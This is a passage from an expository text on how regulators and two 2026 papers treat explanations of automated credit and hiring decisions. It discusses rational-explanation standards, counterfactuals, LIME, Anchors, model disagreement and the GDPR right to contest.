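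Insurance supervisors have long accepted less than proof of a cause. In a 2020 paper on predictive models, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together US state regulators, asks insurers for a "rational explanation" of the variables they use. This means explaining plausibly, in terms an educated layperson can understand, how a variable relates to the risk of a loss. The association explicitly does not require strict proof of causality. The 2005 edition of the US actuarial standard on risk classification likewise lets actuaries use a characteristic that is related to expected costs without showing that it causes them.

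The bank's use of income would pass such a test, because people with higher incomes usually have longer tenure, which helps them repay. That explanation is true, but it justifies giving points for income only as a way to predict repayment.

A requirement for a rational explanation can exclude variables that nobody can make sense of, but it can't separate true explanations from believable false ones. In the simulated subscription business from an earlier section, it seemed reasonable that advertising would increase renewals, but advertising had no effect on them.

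US credit law also accepts prediction in some cases. Regulation B lets lenders use an applicant's age in a scoring system if the system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" and does not count old age against anyone. The lender does not have to show that age affects repayment.

Other supervisors expect more scrutiny of models that carry more risk. One example is Canada's Guideline E-23 on model risk, which takes effect for federally regulated banks and insurers on 1 May 2027. Under this approach, a bank might have to justify every variable in a model that decides loans but not in one that sorts incoming mail.

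### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

The GDPR gives people a right to understand an automated decision and a right to contest it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that standard explanations of models give people too little to get a decision overturned, although many researchers have assumed that these explanations help people both understand and contest decisions.

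They distinguish two ways in which a refusal can be wrong. It is normatively incorrect if the applicant would in fact have repaid. It is epistemically incorrect if it conflicts with the rule

approve if P(repays | X = x) > τ,

where x stands for the applicant's true features and τ is the probability of repayment that the bank requires. Suppose τ is 90 per cent. The bank will then refuse many people with an 80 per cent chance of repaying, and most of them would have repaid. Those refusals are normatively incorrect but epistemically correct, because they follow from the level of risk the bank has chosen.

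People usually look for mistakes by comparing an explanation with their own sense of what is reasonable. Suppose the bank used a more erratic model, which refused our applicant with savings of 0 but would have approved the same person with savings of −0.1. Less money should not improve anyone's chances, so something is wrong. The mistake is in the approval, not the refusal, because the correct formula would give the applicant with savings of −0.1 a score of −0.2, far below 3.

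Freiesleben and colleagues prove results of this kind for three common methods. A counterfactual explanation can reveal that two very similar people would receive different decisions. If they ought to be treated alike, one of the decisions is wrong, but the explanation doesn't show which.

LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for inputs close to the applicant's. It can reveal that a feature pushes the output in the wrong direction. For instance, asking for a larger loan might seem to increase the chance of approval. This is even weaker evidence, because it shows only that some estimated probabilities for similar inputs are inaccurate, and correcting them might not change any decisions.

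The third method, Anchors, looks for conditions that almost always lead to the same decision in similar cases, such as "low income leads to refusal". These may conflict with what people regard as a sufficient reason for approval, such as high savings. Freiesleben and colleagues show that such a conflict can prove that the model makes a wrong decision in at least one similar case. But if high savings were sufficient and the applicant had them, the refusal would be wrong regardless of the anchor. The difficulty is proving that high savings are sufficient, which an explanation of the model cannot do.

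All three results depend on people's expectations being correct, and those expectations are often wrong. A lender has good reason to treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently, since only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract. An applicant with a very high income may have irregular self-employment and so be more likely to default. Most models also make some errors, so finding one in a similar case is weak evidence about the case in dispute.

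### Evidence for overturning a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence. The first is disagreement among equally good models. A bank building a model makes many choices that the data do not settle, including the random numbers used in training. Other choices would have produced models that predict equally well overall but differ on individual people. Suppose the bank's formula gives an applicant with an income of 0 and savings of 1.48 a score of 2.96, while an equally accurate formula that multiplies savings by 2.05 gives 3.03, so that the applicant's loan depends on an arbitrary choice between the two formulas.

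To measure this, the bank would train a random sample of such models and count their decisions. If 70 out of 100 refuse an applicant and 30 approve, at least 30 of them are wrong, whichever decision is correct. A model drawn at random therefore has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about this person. In general,

P(wrong decision) ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse).

The bound describes the bank's procedure before it picks a model, so it does not imply that a refusal the bank has already made has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. If refusal is correct, the 30 mistaken models are the ones that approve, and the bank used none of them. Disagreement among the models shows that the bank has weak grounds for its decision and good reason to review it, but does not by itself show that the applicant should get the loan.

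The second kind of evidence is an error in the data. If the bank has recorded savings of 0 for someone who has 1.5, correcting the record raises the score to 3 and reverses the refusal. This requires no causal graph, because only the number on file changes. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend that people be allowed to see the data used about them and try a limited number of alternative inputs. The applicant still has to prove the true value, and the argument depends on the bank's model being right.

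The third kind is relevant information that the model never considered. For example, the bank refuses an applicant with an income of 1 and savings of 1, whose score is 2.5. The bank does not record job tenure. If the applicant can prove a tenure of 1, the best prediction of repayment becomes 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, which is enough for approval. About 24 per cent of applicants with these records have a tenure that long, so even with the best possible score from its records, the bank refuses many people it would approve if it knew their tenure.

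Causal knowledge helps an applicant most in this case. An applicant who understands that income earns points only as a sign of tenure knows to bring proof of tenure. An explanation of the score would list income and savings without showing that tenure matters.

Freiesleben and colleagues support the third kind of evidence with a theorem that ideal predictions lead to no more normatively incorrect decisions, on average, when they use more information. If every mistake counts equally, this is certain only when the bank approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay. If the bank instead requires a 90 per cent chance of repayment, it lends to everyone in a group of applicants with a 95 per cent chance, and 5 per cent of those decisions are mistakes. New information then shows that two-thirds of the group are certain to repay, while the other third have an 85 per cent chance. The bank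 now refuses that third, most of whom would have repaid, so about 28 per cent of its decisions are mistakes.

A threshold of 90 per cent implies that the bank regards a bad loan as nine times as costly as a wrongful refusal. More evidence improves the bank's decisions by that standard, even though it can lead the bank to wrongly refuse more applicants.

Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to all three kinds of evidence. The right to express a point of view would let applicants submit new information, and the right to an explanation would cover alternative inputs and disagreement among models. They also cite a recital, part of the regulation's introductory text, that calls on companies to correct inaccurate data and minimise errors.

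The judgment in CK's case supports parts of this reading. People must be able to understand which of their data a company used, and the court's remark about varying the data fits well with trying alternative inputs. The court's summary does not mention other models the company might have trained. The part of the reading that concerns such models rests on a broad sense of "explanation" and on a recital, which can guide interpretation but does not create a right by itself.

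Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals would be expensive and could expose trade secrets. But they argue that the right to contest means little without such evidence, and that a company that cannot provide it perhaps should not automate the decision.

### Enough for a review

A counterfactual looks more useful if it only has to start an investigation. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish evidence that justifies reviewing a decision from evidence that justifies overturning it. They apply the lower standard to contesting a decision, which requires only information that shows a serious possibility of error.

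Huang and Grote's clearest case is discrimination. If a job applicant learns that the model would have offered an interview to the same person with a different race, that fact alone can justify a demand for review. In their example, a rejected applicant named Kenji would have got the job with one more year of experience, and also if he had been white. They argue that he may rely on the fact about race even if the software ranks the extra year as the smaller change.

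In other cases, the counterfactual is not enough. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was rejected for low-skill service jobs because of personality tests. For his complaint, he needed to know that better test results would have led to an interview, but he also had to show that his illness had affected the results and was irrelevant to the work.

In an invented medical example, a model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue. According to a counterfactual explanation, the model would not predict this if he ate meat. This makes sense for most people because vegan diets tend to contain less iron, but Yaojun has too much iron because of thalassaemia, a blood disorder. He can use the counterfactual to argue that the model's reasoning does not apply to him, but only if he knows enough medicine to see the conflict. In the terms of Freiesleben and colleagues, the counterfactual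 helped him find relevant information that the model did not consider, namely his diagnosis.

Huang and Grote agree that counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to find plain mistakes in the data. If a bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio for a mortgage applicant, she would discover the error only if the explanation mentioned that ratio, so it is easier for the bank to show her the file.

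A company can also choose which counterfactuals to reveal, and it has little reason to pick those that would support a complaint. Asking for all of them quickly becomes impractical, because characteristics have to be tested in combination as well as one at a time. A model might still reject a woman who isn't white if only her race or only her sex were changed, but approve her if she were a white man. Five yes-or-no characteristics can be changed, alone or together, in 31 ways.

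Huang and Grote therefore want applicants to ask the model several questions of their own choosing, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. Applicants would have to be limited to a certain number of questions, because with enough answers someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Huang and Grote accept that case workers cost money, and warn against treating counterfactual explanations alone as a cheap solution.

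The two papers therefore differ less than their conclusions about counterfactuals suggest. Both would let people query the model, and both treat an explanation chosen by the company as insufficient. But such queries would not help a member of group B who suspects the bank of discrimination. The score has no field for group membership, so no query could reveal the gap of 1.5 that arises through tenure. Finding that gap requires data on many applicants and a causal analysis, which a supervisor can demand far more easily than one refused applicant can.

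The table shows what the bank might write under each rule about the applicant with average income and savings. None of these answers includes the effect of a raise on actual repayment, which is 1.0 per unit.

| Rule | Operative words | What the question is about | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | "principal reason(s)" | The model's output | Savings (2.31 points short) and income (0.69 points short) |
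| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | "meaningful information about the logic involved" | The model's output | We used your income and savings. With savings of 1.5, your score would have been high enough. |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | "to contest the decision" | Whether this decision was wrong | Proof of higher savings, or of a job tenure of at least 3, could change the decision. |
| AI Act, Article 86 | "the main elements of the decision taken" | One decision, including any human part in it | Your score was 0, and our staff refuse every application below 3. |
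| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | "effects on the decision" | One decision | The score alone led to the refusal. You can ask a member of staff to review it. |
| US insurance commissioners' 2020 paper, applied to the bank | "rational explanation" | The world, without proof of a cause | People with higher incomes have usually held their jobs for longer. |
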